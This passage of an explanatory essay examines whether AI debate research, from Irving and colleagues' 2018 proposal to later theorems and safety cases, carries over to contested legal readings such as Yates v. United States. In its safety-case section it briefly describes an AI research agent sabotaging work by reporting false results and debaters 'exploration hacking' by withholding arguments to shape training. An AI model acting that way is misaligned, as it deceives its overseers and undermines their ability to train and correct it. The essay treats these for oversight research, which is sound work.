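# Whether AI debate results transfer to contested readings of a legal text

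## What is AI debate, and what makes a reading contested?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems that know more or reason better than the people training them. They hoped that a person who could not find the right answer could still recognize it after hearing it attacked and defended. Most later experiments have used questions with a known answer, such as what happens in a passage that the judge cannot read, or whether a piece of code is correct.

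Lawyers often argue about what a statute means, and they can still disagree after they have all read everything relevant. Whether results about AI debate apply to such disputes depends on what the results are and what the lawyers disagree about.

### The debate game

The simplest version has two debaters and five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
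3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each debater tries only to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction in plain language. Irving and colleagues suggested, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

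Their worked example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. The debate follows one line of objection and reply through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, each will steer toward the line that most damages the other's case, so an answer that survives gives the judge some evidence about the unexplored lines. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

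Debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. They did not prove this, and they treat it as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. The intuition is that a liar has to keep inventing details, while the opponent only has to find one that the judge can check. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of a debater who falsely claims that quantum computers can solve every problem in a certain large class. The honest debater asks for the algorithm, the liar has to make one up, and the honest debater can press on its details until they are arguing about a bit of algebra. Irving describes a good debate as one that ends in "some ground fact" that the judge can look up or verify.

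The verdict has two possible uses. In the 2018 proposal it is a training signal that reinforces whatever the winning debater did. Since human time is expensive, a separate model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the debater's opening answer, on the theory that a well-trained debater opens with the answer it could best defend. The verdict can also decide a live question. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that someone who cares a lot about a question could run the debate and judge it in person, partly to learn the reasons for the answer. A court that used AI debate on a pending case would be using it in this second way. A mistaken verdict could then lead to a wrongful conviction or the loss of a valid claim, whereas in training it would be one bad example among many.

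### Judges, comparisons and sides

A weaker judge is a human or AI judge who is less capable or less informed than the debaters on the question. Experimenters usually make the judge less informed, because that is easier to arrange. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their small experiment, the debaters saw a whole handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal.

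Researchers usually test whether debate helps a judge by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the consultant argued for the correct answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half of the time. Scoring the judge's verdicts in either setup requires ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the arguments.

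It also matters who picks the sides. In assigned debate, the experimenter tells each debater what to defend, so on a question with one right answer, someone has to argue for a wrong one. In open debate, at least one debater chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared the two and also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats open consultancy as the cleaner baseline because an assigned consultant must argue for a false answer half of the time, a handicap unrelated to the lack of an opponent.

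In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues stress that debaters may choose what to argue for, and may even agree, "in contrast to a legal argument". They did not want to train a system to fool people. They did assign one honest debater and one liar in their digit experiment, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, a debater free to choose would choose honesty. A defense lawyer, however, must argue for the client even when she privately agrees with the prosecutor's reading of the statute. Assigning sides therefore makes an experiment look more like a courtroom and less like the 2018 proposal.

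### The fisherman and the statute

*Yates v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in February 2015, is an example of a dispute over how to read a legal text. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* (2014) sets out the facts in detail. In August 2007 an officer boarded John Yates's fishing boat, the *Miss Katie*, in the Gulf of Mexico and measured the catch. He found 72 red grouper under the legal minimum of twenty inches, put them in crates and told Yates to bring them to port. Yates had a crewman throw them overboard and fill the crates with larger grouper. When the officer measured the catch again on shore, he saw that these were different fish, and the crewman eventually told investigators what had happened.

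Prosecutors charged Yates under Section 1519 of the federal criminal code, among other provisions. Congress had passed it in 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal and its accountants, Arthur Andersen, destroyed documents on a large scale. Under the official text in *Title 18* of the United States Code, a person faces up to twenty years in prison for knowingly altering, destroying, hiding or falsifying "any record, document, or tangible object", or making a false entry in one, to obstruct a federal investigation. A jury convicted Yates, and the trial judge sentenced him to thirty days in jail.

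This case raises several kinds of questions. Whether Yates ordered the fish overboard is a factual dispute. Witnesses and measurements provide evidence about it, and it has an answer even if nobody ever finds it. The maximum sentence under Section 1519 is settled, since anyone can look it up and no lawyer would contest it. Settled answers can change when the text changes. For example, regulators later lowered the minimum length for red grouper to eighteen inches, and every fish the officer had set aside was longer than that.

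A gap is a matter that the text does not cover. The Department of Justice described one in the law before 2002. One provision made it a crime to corruptly persuade somebody else to destroy evidence but not to destroy it oneself, and an older catchall provision applied only to judicial proceedings already under way. Neither covered a person who shredded his own papers before any proceeding began. A prosecutor could not have solved this by rereading the text, so Congress had to change it.

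That leaves the question of whether a fish is a "tangible object". This is a contested reading: an interpretation of a legal text on which competent lawyers disagree after seeing the same materials. The part about the same materials is important. If two lawyers disagree because one of them has missed a precedent, showing her the precedent may end the matter, and AI debate might be rather good at that. In *Yates* the Justices had the same statute, the same briefs and the same legislative history, and they still split. (The border with gaps is blurry, since lawyers can also disagree about whether a text reaches a matter at all.)

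The justices split four to one to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote for herself, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Breyer and Sotomayor, and held that a "tangible object" in Section 1519 is one used to record or preserve information. Justice Alito agreed that Yates should win but wrote separately on narrower grounds. Justice Kagan dissented, and Justices Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas joined her. In SCOTUSblog's *A fisherman slips through federal prosecutors’ net*, Lyle Denniston pointed out that the vote did not follow the Court's usual ideological lines, so political sympathy does not easily explain how each justice read the words.

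### The arguments from text, context and purpose

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also titled *Yates v. United States*, sets out the opinions. The government's case looks strong from the text alone. The appeals court settled the point in one paragraph, reasoning that a dictionary defines "tangible" as having physical form and that a fish has physical form. Kagan wrote that "A 'tangible object' is an object that's tangible", and she took the word "any" before the phrase as a sign that Congress meant it broadly. Ginsburg conceded the ordinary meaning but argued that the same words can mean different things in different contexts.

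She then relied on three canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes. A word takes some of its meaning from the words around it, here "record" and "document". A general term at the end of a list covers only things like the specific items before it. And a reader should avoid interpretations that make other words redundant. If "tangible object" covers every physical thing, Congress had no need to mention records and documents. Alito added that the statute's verbs, "falsify" and "make a false entry in", fit a ledger much more naturally than a grouper. Kagan replied that the canons are for ambiguous statutes and this one was clear. She wrote that laws against evidence tampering commonly use a three-noun phrase like this one, and that courts had always understood it to cover objects of all kinds.

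Both sides also argued from context outside the sentence. The heading of Section 1519 refers to the destruction, alteration or falsification of "records". The next section concerns corporate audit records, and the two before it concern financial institutions and health care offenses. Ginsburg read this as a sign of limited scope. She also noted that the broad reading would make Section 1519 cover the same conduct as Section 1512(c)(1), which Congress had passed in the same Act. Kagan thought the plurality relied too heavily on the heading, and she saw no real conflict between the two provisions. The government traced the wording to the Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for state criminal laws, where "record, document or thing" covered any physical object. Ginsburg answered that the Code's offense was only a misdemeanor, so its wording was a poor guide to a felony that carries up to twenty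 years in prison.

Both sides appealed to what Congress intended. The Enron scandal involved shredded files, and Ginsburg thought it very unlikely that Congress would have "buried" a general ban on destroying evidence in a provision about financial record-keeping. Kagan and the government cited the Senate report on the bill. The Department of Justice quoted its statement that the provision would "apply broadly" and reach any acts to destroy physical evidence. For any remaining doubt, Ginsburg invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Kagan suspected that the real motive for Ginsburg's reading was discomfort with harsh criminal laws. She shared that discomfort and called Section 1519 "a bad law", but denied that judges may rewrite a clear statute because they dislike it.

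Hardly any of this disagreement is about ground facts in Irving's sense. Nobody disputed what the heading and the dictionary said, or that Enron came before the statute. A debater who misquoted the heading would lose at once, but two debaters who quoted everything correctly could still disagree about how much a heading counts against a plain word, with no checkable fact left to settle it. Alito wrote that perhaps none of his three points would decide the case for Yates by itself, but that together they did. Kagan replied that "the sum total of three mistaken arguments is . . . three mistaken arguments". Under the 2018 rules, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's points, and Irving and colleagues saw that this gets tricky when a case is built from several weak pieces of evidence. They proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that only an overconfident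 one is open to attack, but it is hard to say what the correct confidence in a statutory heading would be.

### Three results that might transfer

People who say that debate works may be referring to a theorem about best play, a measured gain in accuracy, or an incentive to be honest. One doesn't guarantee the others, and a legal dispute poses a different problem for each.

The 2018 paper proves the theorem in a simplified mathematical setting: perfect debaters can lead a limited judge to correct answers on questions far harder than the judge could settle alone. One of the simplifications Irving and colleagues list is that the judge never makes an error. Applying the theorem to *Yates* would require a judge who is reliably right about small interpretive steps, such as whether a heading can narrow a plain word. That assumes such steps have right answers, and legal philosophers disagree about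 whether they do.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments in which human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no such improvement. These percentages measure how often verdicts match the ground truth, so they can't be calculated without ground truth. If an experimenter used the Supreme Court's holding in *Yates* as the answer key, seven of the twelve appellate judges who considered the phrase would count as wrong, because four Justices and all three judges on the appeals panel read it broadly.

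The incentive to be honest concerns how debaters behave, regardless of the judge's score. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that the 2018 hypothesis implies optimal debaters should never lie, given a suitable rule for judges, but that a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. When a reading is contested, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as a lie. Inventing a precedent or misquoting the Senate report would count, and an opponent could expose either in a single statement. But an opponent could not show that it is a lie to say "tangible object" excludes fish, or to say that it includes them. An incentive against lying could therefore keep both debaters' quotations accurate without favoring either reading.

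## What do the theorems about debate guarantee?

In the main theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with H, an algorithm that takes in the question and everything the debaters said, and outputs yes or no. H has to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem is about how hard a question such a weak judge can answer correctly with their help.

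### Adding statements to a debate

Suppose Alice wants H to output yes and Bob wants it to output no. Without debaters, H answers the question q alone, which we write as H(q). If Alice can make one statement x before H decides, she wins whenever there is an x that makes H output yes, written ∃x H(q, x). If Bob can then reply with y, Alice needs an x that makes H output yes for every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

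In the vacation example, x is a destination and y is a rival one. Alice can win only by naming the best place, because Bob will name a better one if one exists. Irving and colleagues point out that two statements are therefore enough to find the best vacation, as long as the judge can compare any two places.

Each extra statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and the judge can handle harder questions:

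| Statements | Condition for yes | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P: a fast algorithm can find the answer |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: a fast algorithm can check a proposed answer |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P: a fast algorithm can check an answer against any one objection |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

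One theorem about debate is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a fast judge H so that best play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. PSPACE includes some very hard problems, such as perfect play in Go with a turn limit or simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

The proof is short because it uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as the alternating formula in the last row. That formula describes a game. If it is true, Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that H outputs yes whatever Bob says. If it is false, Bob can always reply so that H ends up outputting no. So when both play perfectly, the debater with the correct answer wins.

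A short debate can settle the result of an enormously long computation because the debaters repeatedly halve the part in dispute. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the start, middle and end, and Bob picks the half that he thinks contains an error. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After a hundred halvings, a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps is reduced to a single step, which H can check.

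### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving trick with the problem of counting the prime numbers below some large number. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to say how many of them are between 0 and 7. She truthfully says four, which commits her to three between 8 and 15.
2. Bob challenges the range from 8 to 15. Alice says that there is one prime from 8 to 11, which commits her to two from 12 to 15.
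3. Bob challenges 12 to 15. Alice says that there is one prime in 12 and 13, which leaves one in 14 and 15.
4. Bob challenges 14 and 15. Alice says that 14 is not prime, so 15 must be.
5. H tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards the win to Bob.

If Alice had put the false count somewhere else, Bob would have challenged it there. If she had said six and told the truth throughout, every challenge would have ended at a number she was right about. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate over all numbers up to 100 bits long, about 10³⁰ of them, takes a hundred rounds. H still only has to do some addition and test one number.

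This works because nobody disputes that the number of primes in a range is the sum of the numbers in its two halves. It also depends on H being right about 15. If H classified 15 as prime, Alice could win by answering seven, and perfect debaters would reliably lead the judge to the wrong total. We could still call that total wrong, because whether 15 is prime doesn't depend on H.

### Debaters with limited time and judges with opinions

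Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". One problem is that Alice has to know the true count. For 200-bit numbers, the fastest algorithm they cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far beyond any computer. If an honest debater can't work out the truth, a liar might beat her. Another problem is that H is an algorithm, while nobody knows how to write a human judge's judgment as code.

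*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that anybody can question but nobody can look inside. The debate is about the result of a long series of steps, some of which need an answer from the oracle. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

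This kind of debate is called "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does only slightly more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does much less. The judge needs to ask the oracle only a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because more computing power can't make an incorrect step valid.

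Competition lets two debaters prove any PSPACE claim to a weak judge even when the problem involves a black box. Computer scientists already had a method by which a single untrusted AI system could prove any PSPACE claim to such a judge, but it requires a precise mathematical description of the whole problem, which nobody can give for a black box.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras motivate their protocol with the example of a developer who trains a language model to draft laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. Every passage has to be right, but experts can't read every draft in full. Under the protocol, human raters would read only a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract. They count a passage as correct if it is correct by human judgment, and they mention that in the worst case this means a judge in an actual court. So even in this example,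 the theorem's standard of correctness is people's verdicts.

People disagree, so a further version of the protocol lets the oracle answer yes with some probability. In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, whether or not the study is really flawed.

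This version requires a form of stability, meaning that small changes in the raters' answers cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion. It also covers only questions that the full computation would answer yes more than two thirds or less than one third of the time. In *Yates*, 58% of the appellate judges read "tangible object" broadly. If the chance of a yes were also 58%, it would fall between these thresholds, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about the verdict.

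Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They prove that a single system can be enough when the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can then spot-check a few answers. They suggest making a task more robust by asking several people and taking the majority view. But in *Yates* nine justices voted, and a single changed vote would have reversed the result.

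### How little the judge has to read

How much of a debate the judge has to read also matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly.

The problem is represented as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks it. Pointing to one gate out of s takes about log₂ s bits. The judge reads those bits and three of Alice's, which give the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is about log₂ s + 3, so doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to what the judge reads.

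For every problem that an efficient debate can decide, the judge provably needs to inspect only a few bits. For an input of a million bits, the estimate is around 20. The judge can't manage with far fewer if the answer depends on the whole input, because some parts of the input could then never affect the verdict.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is an opaque AI model, or when the judge has to consult people about their values. The transcript may also be enormous, even though the judge reads only a small part of it.

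I think the larger obstacle for a legal text is that everybody has to know the circuit in advance. Alice and Bob can disagree about the output of a gate, but not about which gates the circuit should have. Justices Ginsburg and Kagan disagreed about how much the heading of Section 1519 should count, which is a disagreement about how the circuit should be built.

### From a proof to a trained system

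The proofs differ in detail, but applying them to real debates requires roughly these premises:

- The judge is a fixed function. The same question and the same statements always lead to the same verdict, or at least to the same odds.
- The judge is reliable about the smallest steps, where the debate ends.
- Both debaters play as well as possible. The 2023 protocol asks this only of the honest one.
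- The debaters are matched in strength. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute.
- The debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. If a coin stays hidden, it is useless to debate whether it landed heads or tails.

A developer would still have to show that an actual AI system meets these conditions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe how a developer might do this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

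The developer has to defend four claims: that training has brought the debaters close to best play, that debaters who play that well mostly give correct answers, that the error rate stays low once the company starts using the system, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

Training may not produce the best play that the theorems assume, because it can only reinforce arguments that a debater tries. A debater could hold back a strong counterargument to keep training from rewarding it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and write that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees against it.

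The developer needs good human input to defend the claim about correct answers. Random mistakes by human judges should average out over many debates, but systematic ones will not. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

Since the questions may change after training, they also want the developer to keep running debates and retraining the system while the company uses it. This *online training* works only if a few mistakes do little harm before the next update. Their research setting may meet that condition, but a criminal case doesn't, because correcting the system later can't give a wrongly convicted defendant back his time in jail. They also restrict the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, and exclude questions that involve value judgments.

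To explain how a developer could know that the answers are correct without an answer key, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary process, M, that is far too large to run. M expands every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide at the end of every line. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same outputs as M, and separately that M's outputs are mostly true. The debate theorems help with the first task but not the second. The second is the hard part in *Yates*, because the Justices might still have split after hearing every possible argument.

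Buhl and colleagues mention another way M can go wrong that matters for law. A debater might define a term differently in different parts of an argument, and nobody would notice if each human judge saw only one part. Kagan accused the plurality in *Yates v. United States* of a similar inconsistency. Ginsburg's redundancy argument relied on "object" in Section 1512(c)(1) covering every physical object, but she read "tangible object" in Section 1519 of the same Act more narrowly. A judge who saw only the argument about the heading would have missed the mismatch. Some protocols let a debater expose such an inconsistency by cross-examining the opponent, although Ginsburg would reply that the same word can mean different things in different places.

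### Two judges, one statute

The theorem's guarantee is relative to H. A very short debate about *Yates* illustrates this. Alice argues that Section 1519 covers the fish, and Bob argues that it does not. Alice makes one statement, then Bob makes one. The judge scores both statements, and the higher score wins, with ties going to Bob.

Each debater has two statements available, one about text and one about purpose. Alice can cite either the fish's physical form or the Senate report. Bob can cite either Alito's point about the verbs or the Enron scandal.

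Now suppose that one judge cares only about text and another cares only about purpose:

| Statement | Debater | Score from the text judge | Score from the purpose judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish has physical form | Alice | 3 | 0 |
| The Senate report said "apply broadly" | Alice | 0 | 1 |
| "Makes a false entry in" does not fit a fish | Bob | 2 | 0 |
| Congress was responding to Enron | Bob | 0 | 2 |

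Before the text judge, Alice opens with the fish's physical form and scores 3. Bob's best reply scores 2, so Alice has an opening x that beats every reply y, and the verdict is that the statute covers the fish.

Alice's best opening before the purpose judge is the Senate report, which scores 1. Bob replies with Enron, scores 2 and wins, so the verdict is that the statute does not cover the fish. He would also have won if Alice had opened with the fish's physical form.

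Both debaters played perfectly in both debates, and nobody lied. Each verdict is correct for its judge in the sense the theorem uses. I made up the scores, but the theorem allows them because H can be any fast algorithm.

The contrast between text and purpose is also a simplification. Kagan thought the purpose of Section 1519 supported her reading. She argued that it could fully close the gap in the older law only if it covered every kind of physical evidence that the older law did. A purpose judge who agreed with her might give the Senate report a 3, and Alice would win again. So even two judges who both care about purpose can return opposite verdicts after perfect debates.

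A longer debate is not guaranteed to fix this. Bob could use an extra round to argue that the text judge should care about purpose. If that argument would persuade her, H already includes her openness to it, and perfect debaters will take it into account. If it wouldn't, her verdict will stay the same. Either way, best play produces her *considered verdict*, the one she would reach if both sides argued as well as possible. Two judges who start with very different views might have the same considered verdict, but the theorem doesn't imply that they will.

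The judge's function completely determines the function that a debate computes, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. This is easy to miss because Irving and colleagues start with a problem that already has right answers, then choose a judge to fit it. To count primes, for example, they choose a judge, H, that can correctly test whether a number is prime. In a legal dispute, we start with the judge. If we choose the text judge, the debate correctly computes what the text judge would conclude.

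For a legal text, the theorem guarantees only the judge's considered verdict. To show that this verdict matches the text's meaning, we would need a separate argument that the judge reads statutes in the right way.

### Which premises does a legal dispute meet?

The premise about evidence is the easiest to meet, since statutes, precedents and Senate reports are public.

AI debaters could be well matched too, perhaps better than human lawyers. The Supreme Court docket for *Yates* (No. 13-7451) lists an assistant federal defender from Tampa for the fisherman and the Solicitor General for the government. The fisherman won, so unequal resources don't always decide a case. With AI, a developer can use copies of the same model for both sides. Speaking order might still give one copy an advantage, but Irving and colleagues suggest running each debate twice with the order reversed.

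A fixed judge is harder to find. One AI model with fixed settings would qualify, and one person deciding one case might come close. A court's majority vote depends only on its members' votes, but the members change, and they may not apply their own methods consistently. Kagan complained that the plurality's canons "apparently switch on and off whenever convenient". If she was right, a debater could know every rule the plurality endorsed and still fail to predict which ones it would apply.

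The analogy with prime numbers breaks down because a legal dispute may not reduce to steps that H can judge reliably. Suppose that a debate about *Yates* narrows to whether a heading can limit a plain word. Ginsburg began with the heading. Kagan cited a 1947 decision that a heading cannot limit a plain word, and wrote that she knew of no other case in which the Court had begun with the title. H will output an answer to this smaller question, but competent lawyers disagree about it just as they disagree about the fish, so the answer is no easier to check.

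The parts of a legal argument also can't be added together the way counts of primes can. Irving and colleagues say that a debate over one line of evidence works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines all the lines, but they aren't sure that it works in general. Lawyers have no agreed formula for combining a heading, a list of verbs and a Senate report, so the judge has to supply one, and it becomes another part of H.

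Buhl and colleagues use a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, in their safety case. Its theorems give no guarantee for problems that have no perfect answer. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, that in those cases "the debate could output anything".

Best play is hard to verify in any field. In Go, we can at least compare a program with stronger programs and count its wins under fixed rules. But when a debater loses an argument about a statute, we can't tell from the verdict alone whether it was defending the weaker reading or missed the best argument for the stronger one.

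## Can a disputed reading be correct?

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether one reading of a statute can be weaker than another whatever the judge thinks. If it can, a debater that loses an argument about a statute may have been defending the weaker reading. AI debate depends on the answer because the method is meant to favor the honest debater, and it is hard to say what honesty about a reading would be if no reading is correct.

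### Right answers that nobody can prove

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nearly every hard case has a right answer. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), he discussed *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. The statute on wills did not mention murderers, so on a plain reading Palmer would inherit. The court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

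Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law, although no legislature had enacted it. If the law includes principles as well as rules, it can still settle a case that the rules don't. In *Hard Cases* (1975) he imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and skill. Hercules looks for the theory that best explains the existing statutes and precedents. If several theories fit them well enough, he picks the one that gives them the best moral justification. For Dworkin, the correct reading is the one that follows from this theory.

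J. L. Mackie objected in *The Third Theory of Law* (1977) that, on Dworkin's account, the choice between theories depends on the judge's own moral views, so different judges will find different answers. Dworkin's best answer, in *No Right Answer?* (1978), is that a mature legal system contains so many statutes and decisions that real ties should be very rare, and that a legal claim can be true even if nobody can prove it to every competent lawyer. This deals with ties better than with Mackie's objection, since two judges with different moral views could each see no tie and still disagree.

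If Dworkin is right, a successful debate has to reach the reading that Hercules would reach. Hercules resembles M, the process in Buhl and colleagues' safety case that is far too large to run, except that M sends its smallest questions to simulated human judges and Hercules answers them himself. One of the two debaters in *Yates* is then defending something false, so the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie keeps its ordinary meaning. But the claim might still be wrong, because if a reading can be true when nobody can demonstrate it, the honest debater may have no argument that shows that the other side is wrong.

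### A settled core and a choice beyond it

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a rival account in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). In his example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

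In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained that rules have a penumbra of unclear cases because general words have uncertain edges and lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. Lawmakers who were thinking of ordinary cars when they banned vehicles from a park never decided how much peace they would give up so that a child could play there with an electric toy car. When that case comes up, a judge has to make the choice for them.

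Dworkin objected that if judges make law when it is unclear, they treat the loser unfairly. If the judges in *Yates* had adopted the broad reading by making new law, Yates's conviction would have rested on a rule that did not exist when the fish went overboard. Lawyers also argue as if the law already exists, and both sides in *Yates* claimed that it supported them. Hart replied in a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994 after his death, that when the law is unclear, nobody has a settled expectation to upset, and that the way judges talk doesn't prove they are finding law rather than making it. This reply is hardest to accept in criminal cases, but there the rule of lenity requires judges to resolve any remaining ambiguity in the defendant's favor.

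On Hart's view, a debate should first establish whether the case is in the core. If it is, one answer is right and the other is false, and the claim about lying applies as usual. If it isn't, "the law already covers fish" and "the law already excludes fish" are both false. Two debaters assigned to these sides would both be defending a falsehood, and neither would gain by admitting it, because the judge has to pick one of them. An open debate does better, since a debater could answer that the law doesn't settle the question. But a court would still have to choose a reading, so the debate would have to continue about which choice is better.

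Judges can also disagree about which cases fall within the core. Kagan thought the fish was a plain case, but five of her colleagues did not.

### Right relative to a method

Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) for textualism, under which judges read a statute's words as a reasonable reader would have understood them when the legislature enacted them. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in *Active Liberty* (2005) for purposivism, under which judges give more weight to the statute's purpose and to the consequences of each reading. The two justices voted on opposite sides in *Yates*.

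Scalia and Breyer each thought his own method was better. A relativist about method says that a reading can be correct only given a method, and that the text doesn't determine which method to use. Cass Sunstein defends a version of this view for constitutional law in *There Is Nothing That Interpretation Just Is* (2015). He argues that the idea of interpretation is compatible with several methods, so judges have to choose among them by asking which would make the constitutional system work best. He thinks some methods are better than others, but that the reasons for preferring one are moral and practical.

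One objection to relativism is that it makes real disagreements disappear. If Ginsburg is right given her method and Kagan is right given hers, they haven't contradicted each other, though they plainly thought they had. The relativist can reply that the justices still disagree about which method courts should use, and about whether Yates's conviction should stand.

A more damaging objection is that people who share a method also disagree. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court decided whether a ban on job discrimination "because of sex" protects gay and transgender workers. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that it does, Justices Alito and Kavanaugh wrote dissents, and all three claimed to follow the text. A relativist can define the method more precisely, for example by saying whether readers' expectations in 1964 count. But each refinement leaves fewer judges who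 accept the method. With enough refinements, every judge has a private method, and "correct given the method" means the same as "correct for this judge", which is all the debate theorem guarantees.

This position has a practical advantage for AI debate because the experimenter can specify the method in the question. "Would a textualist read 'tangible object' to include a fish?" is more likely to have a definite answer than "Does 'tangible object' include a fish?" A debater who told the judge that textualists give Senate reports great weight would be saying something false, and the opponent could quote Scalia to show it. The claim about lying therefore has a meaning within each method, but no obvious meaning when the debaters argue about which method to use.

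### Materials that support either side

Critical legal studies was a movement of mostly American law professors that began in the late 1970s. Its members went further than Hart and argued that legal materials can support opposite results even in cases that look easy. Duncan Kennedy had argued in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) that private law contains two opposed ideals, individualism and altruism, and no higher principle that ranks them. A skilled lawyer can therefore build a respectable argument for either party. Karl Llewellyn had made a similar point in 1950, when he published a list of canons of construction that paired each canon with another that would defeat it.

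In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication* (1986), Kennedy described what this is like for a judge. Striking bus drivers lie down in the street to block the buses, and the company asks for a court order to stop them. The judge sympathizes with the drivers, but the law seems to him to favor the company. So he searches the precedents for distinctions and competing principles, and he can't know in advance whether he will succeed. Kennedy thought the constraint the judge feels is real but partly reflects how much work the judge has done.

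Lawrence Solum objected in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987) that law can rule out many results without narrowing them down to one. He called such law underdeterminate, as opposed to indeterminate. Nobody in *Yates*, for example, argued that Section 1519 allows a forty-year sentence. Joseph Singer had already replied in *The Player and the Cards* (1984) that lawyers can predict such results because judges share habits and a culture, and that the texts compel nothing. It is hard to see what evidence would decide between these explanations, because we never observe a text apart from the habits of its readers. Solum's weaker claim is still enough to explain *Yates*, where everybody accepted most of the law and disputed one phrase.

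If the critical scholars are right, there is no correct reading for debate to find, and the verdict will reflect the judge's politics or the debaters' skill. Only false statements about checkable facts would count as lies. Kennedy's account also implies that questions lawyers now consider settled could start to look open, because stronger AI debaters can do far more work on the precedents than any human judge.

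### False statements and contested weighing

All four positions leave room for plain falsehoods, and legal arguments often put those right next to judgments that nobody can check. The 1947 decision that Kagan cited, *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, is a good example. A debater might make any of these statements:

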